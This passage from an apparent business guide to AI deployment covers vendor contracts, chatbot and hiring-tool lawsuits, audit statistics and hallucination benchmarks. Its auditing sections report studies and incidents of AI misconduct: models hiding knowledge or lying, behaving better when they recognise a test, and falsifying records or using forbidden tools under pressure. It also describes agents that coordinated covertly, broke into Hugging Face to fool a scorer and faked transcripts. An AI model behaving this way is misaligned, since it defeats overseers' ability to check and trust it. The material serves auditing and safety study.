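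A business can also lose out when access to a model is interrupted or another model is substituted. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that customers lost access to both models on 12 June 2026, after a US government export-control directive. Anthropic could hardly have promised continued access in defiance of the directive, but a contract can specify whether customers get a refund and which model they may use in the meantime. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps passed some flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The coding product Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, which testers had to find to know which model's answers they were grading.

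Rights to test also vary. Amazon Web Services, which hosts models from several vendors, has let customers publish benchmark results provided they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and accept that Amazon may benchmark their products in return. Vendors' usage policies often forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, which a tester may need to do. Before testing, the deployer should get written permission that also covers any outside auditor.

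A deployer with enough buying power can ask for clauses on the following points. A smaller one will probably have to accept the standard terms, but can use the same list to compare vendors.

| Clause | What it should settle |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | How many weeks' warning the vendor gives, and whether this covers its filters and instructions as well as the model |
| Fixed version | Whether the deployer can stay on the version it tested, and until when |
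| Substitution | Whether another model may answer, and how the response identifies it |
| Testing | Who may test, by what methods, and whether they may publish the results |
| Data | Who can read the prompts, how long the vendor keeps them, and whether it may train on them |
| Complaints | Which records the vendor must supply when an applicant, customer or regulator asks |
| Liability | Whether a higher cap applies to discrimination claims and data breaches |

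### When a company's own chatbot is wrong

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on Air Canada's site that said the airline would not apply the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused.

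Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information the chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

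The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. But its reasoning did not depend on the technology behind the chatbot, and the insurer's assistant could easily make the same mistake. If the assistant tells a customer that a policy covers burst pipes and links to a clause that excludes them, the insurer should not count on the link as a defense. Moffatt sued the airline and did not need to find out who supplied its software.

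### When applicants sue the vendor

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can also be liable. Workday sells human-resources software that can score, sort, rank and screen job applicants. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes one feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening features and was rejected for all of them, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

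Several rulings only let claims go forward. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that Workday argued it was not the applicants' employer, but Judge Rita Lin allowed the suit because it adequately alleged that Workday acted as its clients' agent. At that stage, a court takes the alleged facts as true. According to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claim of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others.

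In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective, which applicants aged 40 and over can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the court found a sufficient allegation of a "unified policy," the use of Workday's recommendation system. The certification was preliminary and mainly allowed Mobley to notify other applicants. According to a timeline by the recruiting consultancy Integral Recruiting, the court widened the collective in July 2025 to include people processed by Workday's HiredScore features, and in December ordered Workday to produce its customer list.

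The suit grew again in 2026, adding three named plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In June, Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to it. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Judge Lin called the position "odd" because the company has its headquarters in California. Later that month, Morgan (2026) reported in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* that the claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act could go ahead.

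Lin has also decided some questions of law, including whether the federal age discrimination statute lets job applicants, and not only employees, sue over disparate impact. Workday argued in January 2026 that it does not, according to HR Dive, and two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Lin rejected the argument in March, according to Integral Recruiting, so the age claim survived. An applicant suing in one of those other circuits could still lose on the same point.

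Strydom reports a further ruling that the agent theory covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening on criteria that an employer set itself. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the employers own the data and keep it in accounts that Workday is not free to open. If an employer uses such a tool to reject everyone without a degree, it will have to defend that rule itself, with its own records.

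The next dispute is over whether the applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the proposed classes and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It also argues that two companies built the features at issue, and that each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them. The court will hear the request for class certification on 9 March 2027.

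An employer gains little protection whichever way *Mobley* is decided. If Workday wins because its customers made the decisions, applicants will have more reason to sue those customers. If Workday loses as an agent, the employers it acted for can still be sued. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, but the order does not stop private suits such as *Mobley*. An employer should therefore record which features it switched on, which criteria it set and why.

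### What bank supervisors expect of vendor models

Banks have long relied on models they did not build, such as credit scores, and their supervisors have published guidance on checking them. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced their main guidance on the subject, a 2011 document that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

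The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. A bank should understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance. It should have its own staff or outsiders validate the model, then monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose. If the bank customizes the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge," meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made.

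An employer could apply much of this to its ranking tool, but it would be harder than it looks to compare the tool's outputs with what later happened, as the guidance recommends. The employer can see how well the people it hired do their jobs, but it has no such record for the applicants whom the tool ranked too low to interview.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It covers non-generative AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving," so it does not apply to the models that either company would be using. A bank that adopted the insurer's assistant would have to work out suitable controls under its general risk management. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative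 AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

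## What an audit can and cannot establish

An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated claim or standard, by someone who reports the result. The insurer might audit its own assistant before launch, and the employer might pay an outside firm to audit its ranking tool. An audit can support particular claims about a system, but not a general verdict that it is safe. How well it supports those claims depends on how many cases the auditor ran, where the cases came from and what the auditor could see.

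### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the insurer puts 300 questions to its assistant and a claims handler finds no wrong answers. The true error rate may still be above zero. If the assistant gets a share *p* of all questions wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An assistant with a higher error rate would be even less likely to answer all 300 correctly, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

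The same calculation works for any number of questions. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model answers a random sample of 300 policy questions without an error, an insurer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 1%. A single wrong answer among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%. An error rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 wrong answers in a million requests. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the insurer would need 30,000 questions answered without an error, all graded by someone who knows the policies.

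Whether 1% is good enough depends on the use. With the invented figures from earlier, a saving of $4 per answer and a loss of $500 per error, the assistant saves money without human checks only if fewer than 0.8% of its answers are wrong. Answering 300 questions without an error is not enough to establish that, but 375 is. The test is much better at catching common errors. An assistant that is wrong 3% of the time would answer 300 questions without a mistake only about once in 9,300 attempts.

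The bound holds only if the cases are independent. If the insurer writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten ways, it may learn little more than it would from the original 30, and the bound could be close to 10%. The test can also become unreliable if the insurer changes the system prompt after each failure and tries the same questions again. A version with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing, so if the insurer tries 14 such versions, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes. The insurer should keep a fresh set of questions for the final test.

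The bound also holds only for questions like the ones in the test. Staff who write test questions tend to use the policy's vocabulary, while customers misspell words, ask two things at once and leave out important facts. If one in twenty customer questions is in Spanish and the test is entirely in English, the assistant could pass despite getting every Spanish question wrong, which would make its overall error rate at least 5%. Testing on a random sample of real customer messages avoids most of this problem.

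Vendors' results need to be read the same way. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorized target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but zero failures in 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

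### Whether outputs are enough

Most deployers, and most of the auditors they hire, have only black-box access to the model. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit and give five reasons. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, responds to all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She argues that an auditor's job is to find out whether a system is harming people, and that somebody else should work out why.

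Casper and colleagues first point out that nobody can test every possible input. Testers therefore rely on rules of thumb about which inputs matter, and they miss failures that typical test sets do not reveal, such as a hidden trigger that switches on bad behavior. O'Neil replies that she does not use invented inputs. She collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people. An auditor of the ranking tool would collect every past application and its score, and could use them to determine whether the tool advanced a smaller share of women than men last year. A new tool has no such records, though the employer can run old applications through it before launch. Past records also cannot rule out a trigger phrase that no applicant has used yet, such as hidden text telling the model to give a résumé top marks.

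Black-box access also prevents an auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. If the insurer's assistant refuses to help a customer exaggerate a claim, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter. O'Neil agrees that the auditor cannot tell which, but does not think it matters, because the auditor should determine whether something is going wrong and leave others to find the source. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to act, but the insurer needs to know the source, because if the refusals come from the vendor's filter, they may stop when the vendor changes it.

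The two sides disagree most about misleading results. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. O'Neil answers that she does not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. She is right if the claim is about the employer's own past applicants, since a low score denies an applicant the interview however it was computed. Her argument is weaker for a claim about future applicants. A tool that penalizes gaps in employment may show no difference between men and women in a year when few applicants had gaps, and a large difference the next year.

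Casper and colleagues write that black-box methods often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision, and that the explanations language models generate for their decisions tend not to match how those decisions were produced. O'Neil largely agrees, saying that explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" and that auditors should look for harm instead. But an employer covered by Colorado's new law cannot do without explanations, because it has to tell rejected applicants what part the tool played in the decision.

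The remaining objection is that an auditor who sees only outputs can give the developer a list of failures to train the model on, but this training may not remove the underlying fault. O'Neil considers repair a separate job from auditing and sees a conflict of interest in doing both. Auditors who also sell repairs have a reason to find problems, or to find only the problems they can fix. The employer therefore has a good reason to hire separate firms, but a separate repair firm cannot help if the fault is inside a rented model, because only the vendor can repair it.

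So O'Neil's method suits claims about what a system has done to people, and the case for deeper access is stronger for claims about what it might do. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect many conversations in which the model did not pander to the user's politics, but it might do so in the next one. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If every classifier the auditor tried failed, the model probably does not represent the difference and so cannot act on it. This is better evidence than outputs alone, though a better classifier might still succeed.

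Vendors resist such access because they fear losing trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that the vendor could run the auditor's programs on its own servers or host the auditor in a secure room, as nuclear facilities do for international inspectors. An ordinary business using the model is unlikely to get either arrangement, so it needs to know which claims it can support without one.

### What access, queries and computing power each add

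Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from each of these three resources. In each of three simulated audits, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the model the probe had access to, how many queries it had, and its size, which stood for the auditor's computing power. They could then look for trade-offs, such as how many extra queries would make up for not seeing inside the model.

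The probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. On a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Giving the probe access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone, so an auditor mainly needs more of them.

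In this test, the probe had to detect a developer who falsified answers to the auditor's queries by returning the model's response to a different input. The developer chose a similar input that flipped the prediction but kept the model's apparent confidence about the same.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.

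With only the model's predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output (a stage of the model's internal calculation) added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe could see more than the prediction. An auditor who depends on the vendor to run the tests and send back the answers should therefore not expect to catch a vendor that cheats carefully from those answers alone. A deployer that sends its own queries to the endpoint avoids this trick, though it may still need to test which model is answering.

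**Lies.** For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

| What the probe had | AUROC |
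|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer helped the probe more than having thirty times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. But scores varied widely between models. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from Mistral, so an access rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

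The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes did no better than guessing on two of the language models. Extra transcripts often made the results on new lies slightly worse, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor who reports that a lie detector works has to specify which kinds of lie it works on.

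Even a good detector raises many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of honest replies. It flags 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so only one flag in twelve is correct. Most of the insurer's wrong answers would also not be lies in this sense. An assistant that misreads an exclusion clause, for example, may never have had the right answer.

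These experiments are better evidence about which resource matters than about how much of it an auditor needs. The classifiers in the fairness and falsification audits took five numbers as input and learned from randomly generated data, while the ranking tool reads whole résumés. Goyal and colleagues trained the fairness probe on more than a thousand models whose gaps they already knew. An auditor of the ranking tool has one model with an unknown gap and would compare the groups' average scores. The finding that fairness audits need cases more than internals probably applies to the ranking tool too, because it follows from the definition of a gap, but the sizes of the improvements probably don't.

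### Looking for something the model hides

An audit is harder when the auditor does not know what to look for. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group builds a hidden flaw into a model and other teams try to find it. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, described by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, but a team limited to the API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which made the difference. It does suggest that a company renting a model through an API should not claim, based on its own tests, that the model has no hidden objectives.

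Concealed knowledge may be harder to detect from the outputs of larger models. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models hide what they knew about a subject such as athletes or wars, then asked them for short stories on unrelated themes. They trained classifiers to tell from the stories which models were hiding something. The classifiers were 98% accurate when the models had been retrained to hide their knowledge, partly because the retraining had made the models less fluent and more repetitive. Accuracy was 63% when the models had only been instructed to do so in the prompt. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifiers detected prompted concealment no better than chance, even after training on text from the model being audited.

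Vendors can put instructions ahead of a deployer's prompt, and a company may want to know what those instructions are. If a vendor told the model to feign ignorance of a subject unrelated to insurance, a home insurer could not discover this from the model's ordinary replies. The insurer would have a much better chance if the subject were home insurance, because it could ask about that directly and already knows the answers.

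### Models that recognize a test

Vendors' own system cards show that models can tell when they are being tested. The usual check is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation."

That check misses a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, on two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude.

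| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A reader who saw only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests. However, Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did.

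Donnelly and colleagues then trained an open-weight model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol labeled the answers in which the model had recognized one. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's activations, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues that made the experiment easier than a real audit. At present, white-box access does not solve the problem of detecting when a model recognizes a test.

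With no special system prompt, the model marked with the symbol about 90% of questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, two well-known question-and-answer benchmarks, but only 8% of conversations from a collection of real users' chats. It marked none of the harmful requests in two common safety benchmarks. Other models may respond to other cues, but exam-style questions seem a poor way for a deployer to find out how an assistant treats customers.

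Researchers disagree about how much models change their behavior when they recognize that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes the conflicting findings. One group found that a model's written remarks about being tested had little effect on its benchmark answers. Another found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and a third found that thinking about being tested reduced models' covert rule-breaking.

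Newer experiments mostly find that models behave somewhat better when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models as controllers of simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models differed in the same direction. But the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways, and suspicion did not always help. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, but it decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and it did.

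Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, come closer to isolating the cause because they ran the same tasks with and without a notice that the model was being evaluated. They planned 39,165 runs on seven open-weight models. The notice had weak effects. With it, the models tended to falsify fewer records and use a forbidden tool less often. In a task where the misconduct was deliberately answering badly, they also tended to do worse on questions about hazardous subjects relative to harmless ones.

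Other changes to the task had much larger effects. The record-keeping scenarios included medical claims and the disclosure of water damage, both familiar to insurers. When the prompt implied a version of events that conflicted with the facts, the average rate of false records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. In 18 of 21 comparisons, models also used the forbidden tool more often when the permitted one had failed permanently than when it was only slow. An insurer that tested its assistant only with neutral prompts and working tools could miss these failures. Its audit should include broken tools and customers who push for a particular answer, and the report should state the conditions tested.

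According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, when Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns it associated with Claude Mythos recognizing a test, the model's misaligned behavior increased, especially its cooperation with people trying to misuse it. If so, ordinary tests made the model look better aligned than it was.

Sometimes the right response to a doubtful test result is to withdraw the claim based on it. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to report full results for three staged scenarios that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic said in the system card, as quoted by Willison (2025), that it did not trust the results to represent behavior in similar real situations.

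The insurer can check with modest effort whether its test was representative. After launch, the claims handler who graded the test can grade a random sample of live answers by the same rules. If live answers are wrong noticeably more often than test answers, the test was unrepresentative, whether or not the model detected that it was being tested.

### How the terms of an audit limit its findings

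Auditors can answer only the questions they have agreed to ask, using the time and records they are given. A 2026 investigation at OpenAI is an unusually clear example because the investigators published their terms.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the evidence at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic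 scorer worked so that they could fool it.

According to the full report from METR (2026), OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the investigation did not cover this earlier and later activity. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not include whether the safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behavior.

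The report also depended on how much time the investigators had, and would have been noticeably different if they had stopped after the planned two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, for a total of six days, and they substantially revised the report each time. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received another set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first.

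The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious tests of the technique, but they acknowledged that they might have missed subtler ones.

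The investigators had far more text than three people could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

They tested whether their records were complete by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor of the ranking tool could do something similar by taking 100 applications from the recruiters' own files and checking whether each appears in the data the vendor supplied.

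OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators said they had marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. One marked removal concerns how the main model was trained and used. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Goyal and colleagues point out that this was the only outside investigation of the incident, and cite its restrictions as a sign that nobody has settled what authority auditors should have.

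None of this casts doubt on the main findings. The evidence that agents cooperated in the attack is strong, and the investigators' candor makes it easier to judge. But a reader could not cite the report to show that OpenAI's safeguards are adequate, because nobody examined them.

Audits of business software have similar limits, and their reports may disclose less about them. A vendor of hiring software might commission an audit that covers one customer's engineering applicants over three months, then advertise that an independent firm found no bias. An employer hiring nurses should ask who chose the period and the records, which version and settings the auditor tested, what the auditor asked for but did not get, and whether the vendor could edit the report. If the employer commissions the audit itself, it can settle these points in the contract.

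### Matching the claim to the access

An auditor with only black-box access can test, to some extent, whether a model was trained on a particular benchmark or set of copyrighted documents. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict words in a document, with and without similar documents placed before it. The extra text usually helps a model predict words in documents it has never seen, but tends to disrupt its recall of documents it has memorized. On 11 open-weight models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen collections with an average score of 0.95, on the same scale as AUROC.

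The method largely failed on commercial models. It was unreliable for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, results did not clearly differ between older material, which the models had probably trained on, and material published in 2026. Lau and colleagues conclude that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that a vendor used specific data. A deployer that needs to know whether the vendor did so has to see the vendor's records.

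The table sets out what a deployer needs for the claims it is most likely to want to make.

| Claim | Access needed | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's error rate in this use is below a stated limit | Black-box access through the deployer's whole system, a random sample of real questions, and the right answers | An upper bound for similar traffic, while the system stays the same |
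| The ranking tool's results differ between groups by no more than a stated gap | Black-box access or past records, plus each applicant's group | The gap among applicants like those tested, but not its cause |
| A rare, serious failure does not happen | White-box access, so that testers can search for failures and retrain the model, as well as many black-box tests | Stronger evidence than outputs alone, but no guarantee |
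| The training data did or did not include certain material | Outside-the-box access to the data or reliable records of it | A direct answer, if the records are complete. Output tests give only hints |
| A particular fault caused a failure | Logs and control of the deployer's own components. For a fault inside the model, white-box and outside-the-box access | A likely cause, if correcting the suspected fault makes the failure stop |

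## Measuring hallucination in the intended use

Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ by tens of percentage points, because testers set different tasks, count different things as errors and divide by different totals. The insurer needs the wrong-answer share, which is wrong answers divided by all the questions its customers ask. No public benchmark reports this figure, but benchmarks can help the insurer decide which models to try first.

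Researchers do not agree on what to count either. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. If a tester counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, it lowers a model's score as much as an invented answer does. At the insurer, "I don't know" leads to a transfer to staff, while an invented answer may cause a customer to miss a deadline.

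### What the main benchmarks test

The software company Vectara publishes a leaderboard for summarization. Each model must summarize an article using only its contents, and a classifier then checks for claims that the article does not support. The test measures faithfulness errors, so a model can do well without having learned many facts. Google's FACTS benchmarks include a similar test with long documents. In that test, a reply must also address the user's request, so a model cannot score well by giving a short, safe answer. Other parts of FACTS cover recall without documents, web search and questions about images.

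HalluHard, a benchmark academic researchers introduced in early 2026, uses multi-turn conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and coding. The model must cite sources, and graders check whether each source exists and supports the claim. In the original paper, the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, measures what a model can recall without documents or tools. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health, business and software. The model is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then gives each answer one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu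 per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

The insurer's assistant works from policy documents, so the Vectara and FACTS tests resemble its job more closely. But its document search will sometimes return nothing useful, and the model must then either say that it can't answer or make something up. AA-Omniscience gives some idea of which it will do.

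### How to read a "hallucination rate"

AA-Omniscience produces three figures. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, then:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The last formula divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that answered 99% of questions correctly and 1% wrongly would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

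The rate can therefore rise a lot while the number of wrong answers hardly changes. In September, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. The newer model was also more accurate, at 67.2% against 65.4%. Multiplying each model's rate by its share of questions not answered correctly shows that wrong answers rose only from about 22% of all questions to about 24%. The extra correct answers offset the extra wrong ones, so the two models' net scores were level.

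Changing the questions can also change the measured hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% on the earlier question set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the set, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones. Argon's rate on that version is 4%. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores between the two versions, so the lower rate does not show that the model improved.

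### A cautious model and a knowledgeable one

Net scores on AA-Omniscience, the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong, have risen quickly. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at its maximum reasoning setting, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The model therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

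Gemini 4 Argon gets only about 48% right. With a hallucination rate of about 4%, it answers roughly 2% of all questions wrongly.

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 790 | 480 |
| Wrong | 120 | 21 |
| Not answered | 90 | 499 |

The last row includes partially correct answers. This should make little difference, since the September figures imply that they were only about 2% of Fable 5.1's answers.

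Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If an unanswered question carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer a penalty of *k*, the total penalties per 1,000 questions are 120*k* + 90 for Fable and 21*k* + 499 for Argon. The totals are equal when *k* is about 4.1, and Argon, the more cautious model, is better when *k* is higher.

Using the net score is equivalent to setting *k* to 2, which favors Fable. A correct answer earns one point, no answer earns zero and a wrong answer loses one, so a wrong answer scores two points below a correct one, while no answer scores one point below. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) also gives accuracy on this test twice the weight of avoiding hallucination. A company that picks the top model on either list accepts that list's weights, whether or not they suit its business.

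With the invented figures from earlier, a wrong answer costs the insurer $500 and an unanswered question costs the $4 it would have saved, so *k* is 125. Per 1,000 such questions, Fable would cost about $60,400 and Argon about $12,500. For the marketing staff's product names, a wrong answer wastes only $1 of somebody's time, while a refusal still loses the $4 saving. Fable would then be cheaper, at about $480 per 1,000 questions compared with $2,000 for Argon.

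These totals show how the choice depends on the use, but they do not forecast the insurer's losses. Its customers' questions are easier than those in AA-Omniscience, and the assistant can consult the policy. Fable 5.2's score is also for a setup with a fallback model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, the fallback, Claude Opus 4.8, took over in about 8% of tasks across the whole index. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one including the fallback's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. The insurer should look for results from the setup it plans to run.

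A business should also check that it can buy the model. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) described Gemini 4 Carbon, which ties with Argon for the lowest hallucination rate, as open only to selected users. Argon was also restricted to selected users at its launch.

### Tests in law, medicine and finance

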